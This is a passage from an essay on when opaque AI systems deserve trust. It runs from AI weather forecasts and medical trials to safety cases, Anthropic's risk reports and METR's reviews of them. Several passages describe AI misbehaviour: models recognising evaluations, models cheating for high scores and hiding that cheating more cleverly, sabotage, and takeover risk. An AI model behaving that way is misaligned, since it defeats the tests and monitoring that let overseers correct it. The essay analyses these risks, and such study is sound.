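where y is the observed value, and X and X′ are two independent draws from the forecast. Lower is better. An ensemble with a tenth of its members at 45 °C and the rest at 38 °C scores 5.67 on record days and 0.07 on the others, for an average of 0.63. The forecast of 38.7 °C averages 1.26, and forecasting 45 °C every day averages 6.3.

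*Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) applies probabilistic tests of this sort to heat extremes over land. AI ensembles clearly beat the IFS ensemble in every region and at every lead time tested, even when the IFS forecasts were statistically corrected. The AI ensembles also missed fewer records, and weather station measurements confirmed the results. Wessel and colleagues argue that many reported weaknesses of AI forecasts come from comparing single forecasts that aim at different quantities.

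For heat, this is a strong reply to the Science Advances study, but it doesn't settle the question for wind, where AIFS has had a clear weakness. In Magnusson's comparison of forecasts for Storm Éowyn, which struck Ireland and Britain in January 2025, AIFS located the strongest winds better two days ahead. But its wind speeds reached only 33 metres per second, compared with 46 in the forecast made without machine learning. A harbour master deciding whether to close the port would want both the location and the speed to be right.

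Researchers could not have inferred any of these findings about extremes from average scores. Among systems with good average skill, some failed on Category 5 storms, and some later ones produced excellent forecasts of record heat. To find this out, researchers had to collect the rare cases and choose a suitable score for them. They could do this for weather because ERA5 contains decades of global data. A company that wants to know how its chatbot handles a rare kind of emergency may have only a few examples, or none.

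### Believing what nobody can explain

Reliabilism, a theory of justified belief, supports trusting a system like AIFS. In *What Is Justified Belief?* (1979), the philosopher Alvin Goldman proposed that a belief is justified if it comes from a reliable process, one that tends to produce true beliefs. For example, someone who recognises a friend across the street is justified in believing that the friend is there, even if they don't know how the brain identifies faces.

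In *Grounds for Trust* (2018), Juan Durán and Nico Formanek argue that the results of an opaque computer simulation can justify belief if the process that produces them is reliable. A large simulation is opaque because no person can follow all its steps, even if people wrote every line of its code. Durán and Formanek call their position computational reliabilism and name four sources of evidence for reliability: checks of the program and of its results against the world, tests of whether the results hold when the assumptions change, a history of successes and failures, and expert knowledge.

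A track record is only one of these four sources, and the development of AIFS shows why the others matter. The first version got the structure of rising and sinking air in the tropics wrong, and meteorologists could identify the fault because they knew how air circulates there. *Implementation of AIFS v2* (Clare, Hahner and colleagues) reports that the new version forms this pattern correctly, but that such gains in realism did not directly improve scores.

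Some scientists want more than reliability. *The Need for Verification in AI-Driven Scientific Discovery* (Cornelio, Ito and colleagues, 2025) states that "plausibility without proof cannot serve as the foundation of knowledge". The warning is fair for the many, mostly untested hypotheses that language models can generate. But a reliabilist relies on measured success, not plausibility, and the paper itself counts comparison with data as a form of verification. It also points out that the natural sciences have no agreed set of axioms from which to prove everything.

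Colombo (*The seduction of correlation*, 2026) objects that predicting something accurately is not the same as understanding why it happens. He fears that physicists will settle for correlations that fail outside the data, and he doubts whether AI results always have clear conditions under which scientists would reject them. That doubt doesn't apply to weather forecasts, since a thermometer reading on Thursday can show that a forecast of 31 °C was wrong. His point about extrapolation is harder to answer, given the missing cyclones.

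Reliabilism faces a deeper difficulty, which philosophers call the generality problem. The process that produces a belief can be described more or less broadly, and its reliability may depend on the description. A forecast for an Alpine valley on a winter night can be classed as an AIFS forecast, an AIFS forecast for mountains, or an AIFS forecast for mountains on a winter night. AIFS is better than IFS overall but worse for mountains. Likewise, a chatbot that answers 99 per cent of medical questions correctly may be much less reliable on doses of a rarely used drug for small children. The patient's family needs to know how reliable it is for questions like theirs, but narrower categories contain fewer past cases from which to estimate this.

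Durán and Karin Jongsma argue in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?* (2021) that a medical AI's reliability can justify believing its result, but isn't enough to justify a doctor in acting on it. For example, a system might reliably predict that an operation will add three months to a patient's life, but the patient might still prefer to spend the remaining time at home.

### Drugs that worked before anyone knew how

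The bioethicist Alex John London makes the best-known comparison with medicine in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019). Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone understood how it relieves pain, and they still prescribe lithium for bipolar disorder without being certain why it works. London argues that demanding explanations from an AI system at the expense of accuracy would hold it to a standard that medicine doesn't meet. He thinks careful testing matters more, partly because medical theories are often incomplete or wrong. Doctors had a plausible explanation of how certain heart drugs would save lives, for example, but a trial showed that the drugs killed people.

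The comparison with drugs is a strong reply to the view that an explanation is always necessary. It is a weaker defence of general-purpose chatbots, because patients have protections that chatbot users usually lack.

Each tablet of a drug contains the same substance in the same dose, so results from a trial apply to later packets. A developer can get the same consistency by freezing a model's weights, and digital copies match each other even more closely than tablets do. But developers often replace models or change their instructions and tools. Even a frozen model can give quite different advice if a patient words a question differently.

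Drugs also go through controlled trials. When researchers assign patients at random to a drug or a placebo, a large difference between the groups is very probably due to the drug. AI systems can be tested this way too. In Sweden's MASAI trial (Hernström et al., 2025, The Lancet Digital Health), about 106,000 women had breast screening with AI support or standard reading by two radiologists. Radiologists detected 29 per cent more cancers in the AI-supported group, with a similar rate of false alarms and 44 per cent fewer readings. The researchers could measure these effects without understanding the network's weights. Unlike drugs, however, some language models show signs of recognising when they are being tested.

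Finally, regulators approve drugs for particular conditions. MASAI similarly tested its system for one use, on one kind of image, with radiologists making the decisions. Doctors may prescribe a drug for an unapproved purpose, but they know that the evidence for doing so is usually weaker. Most uses of a general chatbot resemble this off-label prescribing, because no trial covers the user's question. London's argument therefore supports trusting an opaque system for a task on which it has been tested, but gives much less support to trusting it for other tasks.

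### When a track record is good evidence

A track record is most informative when new inputs resemble the old ones. ECMWF saw this in 2026, when it upgraded the physics in IFS. The upgrade also changed the analysis that AIFS starts from, and in tests the temperature errors of the first AIFS version rose by up to 20 per cent. The new analysis was meant to be better, but it differed from the data AIFS had trained on. *Adapting the AIFS for 50r1* (Chantry, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes how the developers added five months of trial data from the new system to the training. This removed most of the added error, though errors in the Arctic remained up to 30 per cent higher by one measure, because the new version had not fully learned the effects of snow on sea ice.

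ECMWF knew about this change in advance and could test for it, but in many businesses the inputs change without warning. Bruce Hoadley of the credit-scoring company Fair, Isaac, commenting on Breiman's paper, pointed out that companies usually test a model on a sample of current customers and then use it on future ones. His company rebuilt some of its main products every 18 to 24 months. For a chatbot, attackers are a more serious source of change. No one can control the weather to make AIFS fail, but people do write prompts to make a language model fail, so an operator can't tell from the model's record with ordinary users how it will do against attackers.

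A track record also has to include the failures. Weather station measurements expose bad forecasts, and ECMWF's *Known AIFS ENS forecasting issues* publicly lists false traces of rain in deserts and unphysical patterns over the Andes after about ten days. Other failures look like ordinary events. The painkiller rofecoxib (Vioxx) was on the market for five years before Merck withdrew it in 2004, after a controlled trial confirmed that it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes. A doctor whose patient had a heart attack could not tell from that one case whether the drug was responsible. Similarly, a tenant who reads a good-looking summary of a lease has no reason to suspect that a clause is missing, and will count the summary as a success.

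Feedback has to arrive soon enough to be useful. A ten-day forecast can be checked after ten days, so meteorologists can compare two systems over thousands of places within a season. Someone who takes a chatbot's advice on a pension may wait 30 years to find out whether it was good, and the model will have been retired long before then. On new problems, a system has no record at all. *Radical Empiricism and Machine Learning Research* (Pearl, 2021) gives the example of the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, when data were sparse and unreliable and people had to act mainly on existing models of how epidemics spread. Theory is most valuable in such cases because it can apply knowledge of earlier diseases to a new one.

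The harm from each failure must also be tolerable, because a track record consists of real uses and the bad ones hurt somebody. At best, n uses without a failure support the claim that the failure rate is below about 3/n, so a society that can't survive a single failure can't learn the rate by waiting for one. Operators can often make failures less harmful. ECMWF still runs IFS alongside AIFS, so forecasters can compare the two and fall back on IFS. A programmer can let a language model change a copy of the code and keep the original until the new version has run without trouble for a month. If the same model has permission to delete the company's only database, a month without trouble is much weaker grounds for trust, because a single failure could destroy the company.

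## How researchers and institutions decide what assurance is enough

The more harm a failure could do, the more assurance people usually want before they rely on a system. In 2017, five years before ChatGPT, machine-learning researchers were arguing about how much assurance they could offer.

### The alchemy dispute

That December, Ali Rahimi of Google accepted an award at the field's main conference for a paper he had written with Benjamin Recht ten years earlier. In a speech they had prepared together, he said that machine learning had become alchemy. Alchemists made real advances in metalwork, dyes and glass, he said, but they also thought leeches could cure diseases. Rahimi had no objection to alchemy in a photo-sharing app, but he wanted systems that affect healthcare and public debate to have a firmer basis. He described an engineer whose error rate had jumped from under 25 per cent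 to nearly 100 after another team changed how the software rounded numbers, an effect nobody had predicted from theory.

Rahimi and Recht wanted simple experiments and simple theorems that explain why a method works, not proofs that networks are safe. Their request is closer to learning mechanics than to the verification of seL4.

Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Facebook, replied that engineering has nearly always come before theory. People built telescopes before they had a theory of optics, and steam engines before thermodynamics. He thought the charge of alchemy was dangerous because most researchers had already made the mistake of neglecting neural networks for more than ten years. The networks worked well at the time, and researchers neglected them partly because no theorem guaranteed that training would succeed.

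LeCun's view that research needn't wait for theory has held up well since. If everyone had waited, there would be no foundation models. His examples are less reassuring about when to trust the results. Boilers on American riverboats exploded and killed many passengers while physicists were still working out thermodynamics. The public needed a rule for deciding which boilers were safe enough before the science was settled. In 1852 Congress made inspectors test boilers with water under pressure, which required no theory of heat.

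### Performance in place of understanding

In *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, Timothy Nguyen distinguishes conceptual rigour (clear terms), epistemic rigour (scientific knowledge of why things happen) and operational rigour (reliable performance in use). Aircraft engineers get their operational rigour largely from theory. In AI, Nguyen argues, operational rigour "substitutes" for understanding, because developers measure a system's performance and then train the next one to do better on the same measure.

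He also asks why people call deep learning alchemy but not medicine, which has many gaps of its own. He answers that a doctor can usually place a question at some level, such as the cell or the organ. When a network misbehaves, researchers often can't tell whether to look at single neurons, the interaction of layers, the training process or the data.

Relying on measured performance instead of understanding works only as long as the measurements predict performance elsewhere, and Nguyen lists several ways they can fail to. The test questions may have been in the training data. Image classifiers have learned to recognise cows partly by the grass behind them, so they do worse with a cow on a beach. Small changes in which benchmarks are used can also change which method ranks first.

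Nguyen attributes AI's success to the field's willingness to do without theory, and he expects measurement to remain enough for making AI more capable. For alignment, however, he puts theory first. A capable agent has to avoid certain actions altogether, including in situations unlike any test, so developers need to know what objectives it has learned and how those could go wrong.

Carchidi, writing for the New Lines Institute, an American foreign-policy think tank, takes the stricter view that machine learning can't be trusted in any safety-critical use, where a failure would hurt people or the environment, because rising benchmark scores don't guarantee performance. Carchidi cites the defence analyst Mary Cummings, who compares generative AI with drones. The military spent 30 years developing drones, whereas companies took generative AI almost straight from basic research to the market,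 skipping the stage when engineers test a technology in increasingly realistic conditions. Organisations that use language models now have to rearrange their work around poorly understood weaknesses.

The guarantee Carchidi asks for is not a proof but outputs that are accurate for the intended use and consistent, so that the same input always gives the same output. Consistency helps testers because one trial then shows what the system does with that input. But it is neither necessary nor sufficient for correctness. A route planner could alternate between two equally short routes and be correct every time, and a model with its randomness switched off could keep recommending the same wrong dose.

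Carchidi's standard amounts to measured reliability without regular human supervision, which a data-driven system could in principle meet. Waymo's 96 million miles with nobody at the wheel are the best evidence that one may be approaching that standard, although the cars that stopped during the San Francisco power cut show that it does not yet meet it.

Carchidi recommends that the US government coordinate $1.5 billion of investment over five years in neuro-symbolic AI, which combines neural networks with explicit rules and logic. Generate-and-check is one such approach, and its results in mathematics and cryptography are a good argument for the investment. But someone has to write the rules, and Nguyen notes that older systems built entirely from explicit rules were easy to trace but performed poorly outside narrow settings.

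### What the field agrees on

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) surveyed researchers on some of these questions for its 2025 panel on the future of AI research. Of the 475 respondents, about two thirds were academics. Roughly 60 per cent didn't expect the field to solve problems of factual accuracy and trustworthiness soon, and 76 per cent thought that scaling up current methods was unlikely to produce artificial general intelligence (AGI). Yet 70 per cent opposed halting AGI research until people have full control over such systems, and 77 per cent prioritised designing systems with an acceptable balance of risk and benefit over pursuing AGI directly.

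The respondents chose to take part, so the percentages may not represent the whole field. The forecast about scaling is also more than a year old, and AI has advanced a great deal since then. Most of these researchers didn't expect trustworthiness to be solved soon, but they didn't think work should stop until it was.

Joint statements show a similar pattern. More than 100 participants from 11 countries contributed to the *Singapore Consensus* of May 2025, which sets research priorities in three areas: assessing risks, building trustworthy systems, and controlling systems after deployment. The second area follows the classical order of specifying what a system should do, designing it and verifying the result. But the document is an agreement about what to study, so people could sign it whether or not they expect verification to succeed. It also includes monitoring and intervention in case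 the earlier steps fall short.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 experts and chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, finds that current methods reduce failure rates, but not to the level that many high-stakes uses require. Tests before release don't reliably predict how a model will behave in use, and models now more often distinguish a test from real use. The report therefore favours several layers of safeguards rather than any single one. It also describes an "evidence dilemma" for governments. Acting early may lock in rules that don't work, but harm may occur while governments wait for better evidence.

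### Rules for aircraft and medical devices

Regulators of older technologies have to resolve the dilemma because they must approve or refuse particular products. Aviation regulators do this mainly by controlling how engineers build the software. Their standard, DO-178C, sets 71 objectives for software whose failure could cause a catastrophe and 26 for software whose failure would have minor effects. Engineers have to trace each requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that check it. They also have to trace the code back to the requirements, to make sure that all of it serves a purpose.

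A neural network could meet such rules without serving their purpose. The program that runs it may be a short loop of multiplications and additions, so a few inputs would execute every line, and each line would trace to the requirement "run the network". But the network's behaviour comes from its weights, which don't trace to any requirement.

Europe's aviation regulator, EASA, has responded by moving part of the traceability to the data. Under its 2024 guidance, developers define the conditions in which the system will operate, derive requirements for the training and test data from those conditions, and show that the data cover them. They must also estimate how well the trained model will perform on new inputs. The guidance covers models that stop learning before they enter service, and uses in which the AI assists or works alongside a person. EASA published its first proposed rules on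 trustworthy AI in November 2025.

This suits a system like ACAS Xu quite well. If engineers divide each of its five inputs into ten ranges, there are 100,000 combinations, and a computer can list the ones missing from the data. No one knows what the ranges would be for requests to a chatbot. Even in collision avoidance, full coverage doesn't prove that the network gives the right advice between the examples, so the approach depends on statistical evidence where the older standard relied on people reading code.

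Medical regulators depend less on how a product works. In 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised IDx-DR, a system that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina and gives a result without a specialist. Before testing it on 900 patients in ordinary clinics, its developers set two thresholds it had to exceed: detecting 85 per cent of patients with the disease and correctly clearing 82.5 per cent of those without it. It achieved 87.2 and 90.7 per cent. It therefore missed about one in eight patients with the disease, an error rate that would be unacceptable in a flight computer. The FDA could accept this rate because many patients were having no eye examination at all and the disease usually progresses slowly enough for a later examination to catch it.

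Most medical AI systems reach the American market because their makers show that they are substantially equivalent to a device already on sale, which often requires no new clinical trial. Because models can change, the FDA also lets a manufacturer agree in advance on a plan that describes future modifications and the tests each must pass.

In both industries, someone other than the manufacturer can refuse permission, whereas AI companies mostly set their own tests. Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* describes how OpenAI combines automated evaluations with expert review under its Preparedness Framework, while Google DeepMind runs automatic checks and has specialists attack its models. These tests are a weak point. Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* quotes Anthropic's warning of November 2026 that "a safety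 claim is only as sound as the eval behind it". A model that refused every question about suicide could score well on refusals and still fail someone in a crisis. Another might respond properly to the first message of a conversation but unsafely by the fifth.

### How a safety case is built

No single test can show that a model is safe enough, so some companies now write a safety case, which is an argument from their test results to that conclusion. Safety cases come from industries such as nuclear power and offshore oil. After a fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988, Britain required operators of offshore installations to argue in writing that their own installation was safe, not just comply with general rules.

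A safety case starts with a claim about a particular system in a particular use. Its writers divide the claim into smaller ones until each is narrow enough to support with evidence, and they explain why the smaller claims together imply the large one. For the car whose guard brakes at 43.3 metres, the top claim could be that it won't hit a stationary obstacle on the roads of one town. It would rest on four others:

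- the car stops in time if its brakes perform as the proof assumes (evidence: the proof)
- the brakes do perform that well (track tests and maintenance records)
- the sensors don't overestimate the clear distance (trials with many kinds of obstacle)
- the car doesn't drive on ice (the ice monitor's test results and the town's weather records)

If each of these has at most a 1 per cent chance of being false, the argument has at most a 4 per cent chance of failing. The proof is the strongest part of the argument, but it removes almost none of that doubt, which is about the brakes, the sensors and the weather. Writing the case out shows the engineers where more testing would help most.

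A safety case also gives reviewers specific claims to challenge, but only if its writers were willing to find problems. In 2006 a British Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. The official review found that the aircraft's safety case was full of errors, and that the people involved had widely assumed the aircraft was safe anyway because it had flown for 30 years.

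In 2024 Joshua Clymer and colleagues sorted the arguments that AI developers could make for a model's safety into four kinds. A developer can argue that the model is unable to cause a catastrophe, that outside controls would stop it, that it is trustworthy even though it could do harm, or that credible AI advisers vouch for it. The first is the easiest to support, but it no longer applies once a model is capable enough to cause a catastrophe.

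### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic has published several documents of this type. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) concluded that there was a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk that the company's models would take misaligned actions contributing to a later catastrophe. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed that document and its successors. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which covers a February 2026 report, found that the evidence didn't adequately support a rating of "very low". In March, METR (2026) reviewed the case for Claude Opus 4.6 and disagreed with the company mainly about how likely the alignment tests were to detect a problem in a model that may recognise them.

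According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), one reader's account of the report for security specialists, Anthropic raised its risk rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". The company also disclosed an eleven-month gap in a classifier that it had earlier failed to notice. Because of the gap, it changed an earlier rating for chemical and biological risk, which had relied on a false premise.

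Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) builds its case on misalignment from eight claims. They include the claims that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, that the misalignment Anthropic already knows about would do little harm, and that its list of threats is sufficient. Claim 3 is the boldest: severe misalignment that affects a model's behaviour everywhere and that nobody has noticed is "very unlikely". Four lines of evidence support it:

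| Evidence | How unlikely it makes the misalignment |
|---|---|
| Experience with earlier Anthropic models | Unlikely |
| Experiments with training designed to produce misalignment | Somewhat unlikely |
| The particular training the models received | Somewhat unlikely |
| Tests of the models' alignment | Unlikely |

Claim 3 is stronger than any of its supports, so the argument depends on how they combine. A standard rule from probability shows what this requires:

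new odds of alignment = old odds × P(evidence if aligned) / P(evidence if misaligned)

In a hypothetical case, the odds are 4 to 1 that a model is aligned. An aligned model always passes a certain test, while a misaligned one passes a third of the time. Passing the test raises the odds of alignment to 12 to 1. Passing three independent tests of this kind raises them to 108 to 1, so the chance of misalignment is below 1 per cent. But if a misaligned model that passes one test always passes the other two, perhaps because it recognises all three, the odds stay at 12 to 1 and the chance of misalignment is about 8 per cent. If a misaligned model would pass a single test 80 per cent of the time, one pass raises the original odds only to 5 to 1.

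The report acknowledges as limitations that models may be more aware of being evaluated than Anthropic believes, may have stronger hidden capabilities, and may change suddenly as they grow. It also includes Claude's review of the risk assessment. Errors that Claude points out can be checked, but Claude's approval is weak evidence that models like Claude can be trusted.

METR published its assessment of this part of the report, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, on 20 October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as their best guess, that the risk of catastrophic harm was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less weight to the safeguards and the alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would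 have detected a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also made them think its monitoring was weaker than outsiders could tell.

Jurkovic and colleagues could consistently accept Anthropic's conclusion and reject its case for it, because how dangerous the models were in July 2026 is a separate question from whether Anthropic's methods would have produced a different report if the models had been more dangerous. In Clymer's terms, they accepted the argument from inability and had much less faith in the arguments from control and trustworthiness. A developer can't reuse that verdict for a more capable model, since growing capability removes the main reason for it.

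In November METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tests about twice as fast as in earlier years, mostly with the help of AI. In a companion document, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that the July models posed a low catastrophic risk, and thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

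The terms of such reviews also affect how much assurance they provide. Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. The company could have vetoed publication or removed any passage. To its credit, it removed nothing and the reviewers changed no conclusions, but readers have to rely on the company's restraint. METR had much more access for its November work, when four researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic. The company then redacted the most important evidence, saying that it could help competitors. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) points out that outside access still depends on company policy and that reviewers have far less independence than bank examiners.

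The other difference from aviation and medicine is what happens when the assurance falls short. If IDx-DR had missed its targets, it would have failed by a standard set before the trial. Since its third version, Anthropic's scaling policy, the document behind these risk reports, has instead had flexibility as its basic principle, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. The policy advocate Nathan Calvin says the new version gave up the company's commitment to slow down or stop on its own if it couldn't provide enough assurance. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, disputes the general thrust of Calvin's criticism and defends this change as necessary for flexibility, in a reply reprinted in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. He has a point that a fixed rule can be badly wrong about a technology that changes every few months. But even a well-written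 safety case is less useful as a decision rule if it can't lead to a refusal.

### What the disagreement turns on

Most people in this dispute agree that current models lack correctness guarantees. They disagree about what to do in the meantime, and a rough calculation separates the reasons. Let p be the probability of a disaster if developers release a system now, q the probability if they wait, H the harm from the disaster and B the benefit lost by waiting. Judged by expected harm alone, waiting is better if

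(p − q)H > B

For a program that suggests film titles, H is so small that waiting is pointless. Suppose instead that H is 1,000 times B and p is 1 per cent. If a delay would halve the risk, it prevents 5B of expected harm and loses B, so waiting is clearly right. If it would only lower the risk to 0.95 per cent, it prevents half of B, which is less than it loses. Two people who agree about the danger can therefore disagree about the delay if only one of them expects safety methods to improve in time.

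Whether people can undo the harm matters separately from its size. After a recoverable failure, engineers can find the cause and repair the system, as they did with the first version of AIFS. Staff at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) think superintelligent AI would allow no such repair. In *The Problem*, Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) argue that such a system is very likely to pursue the wrong goals, and that if anyone builds it with anything like current understanding, the expected outcome is human extinction. If they are right, H exceeds any ordinary benefit and no track record can provide the evidence needed, so even a small reduction in risk justifies a long delay. Tegmark and Omohundro's demand for proof starts from a similar view of the stakes.

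In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026), Paul Christiano says he would probably slow AI development now, so that companies and governments have the security and procedures to stop later if they must. Christiano, who leads the Alignment Research Center and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, thinks current training produces models that pursue high scores and increasingly cheat to get them. When developers penalise the cheating, models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly, and he doesn't think anyone can yet count on the proposed fixes. If people built AI as fast and as easily as they could, he would put the chance of a takeover at about 50%.

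Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* makes the opposing case. Its two writers have spent much of their careers arguing against predictions of environmental collapse, and they say they have no special knowledge of AI. They accept that software can do terrible damage without any will of its own, but they have found that new risks usually look much like old ones and that less sweeping measures can deal with them. This is sensible for agents that break into other companies' computers, since ordinary security and better-isolated tests would help whatever the cause. The argument from past technologies is weaker for a system that plans around its safeguards, because few of the older risks involved that.

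Amodei's defence is about B. He argues that a company influences the rest of the industry far more when it is at the frontier, so a developer that stops alone loses influence as well as revenue. Its rivals continue, and p may hardly fall. This is a serious objection to one company pausing, but a much weaker one to a pause that applies to all of them, and Amodei has argued that governments should have the power to block the release of a model.

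Delay can harm users too. When the alternative to an imperfect eye test is no test, the decision to hold it back should account for the patients who will go blind while waiting for a better one. General benefits are harder to count, so either side can easily assume a figure that supports its position.

How soon better methods will arrive depends on the task. Claude and Gemini agents now prove in weeks what would once have taken specialists years, so an operator who needs a verified decompressor or messaging library may not have to wait long. Christiano's centre is looking for mathematical estimates that could serve as a backup if today's alignment methods fail, but so far its best results are for small networks with random weights. Better proof search would not help a tenant who needs a summary of a lease, because there would still be no specification to prove the summary against.
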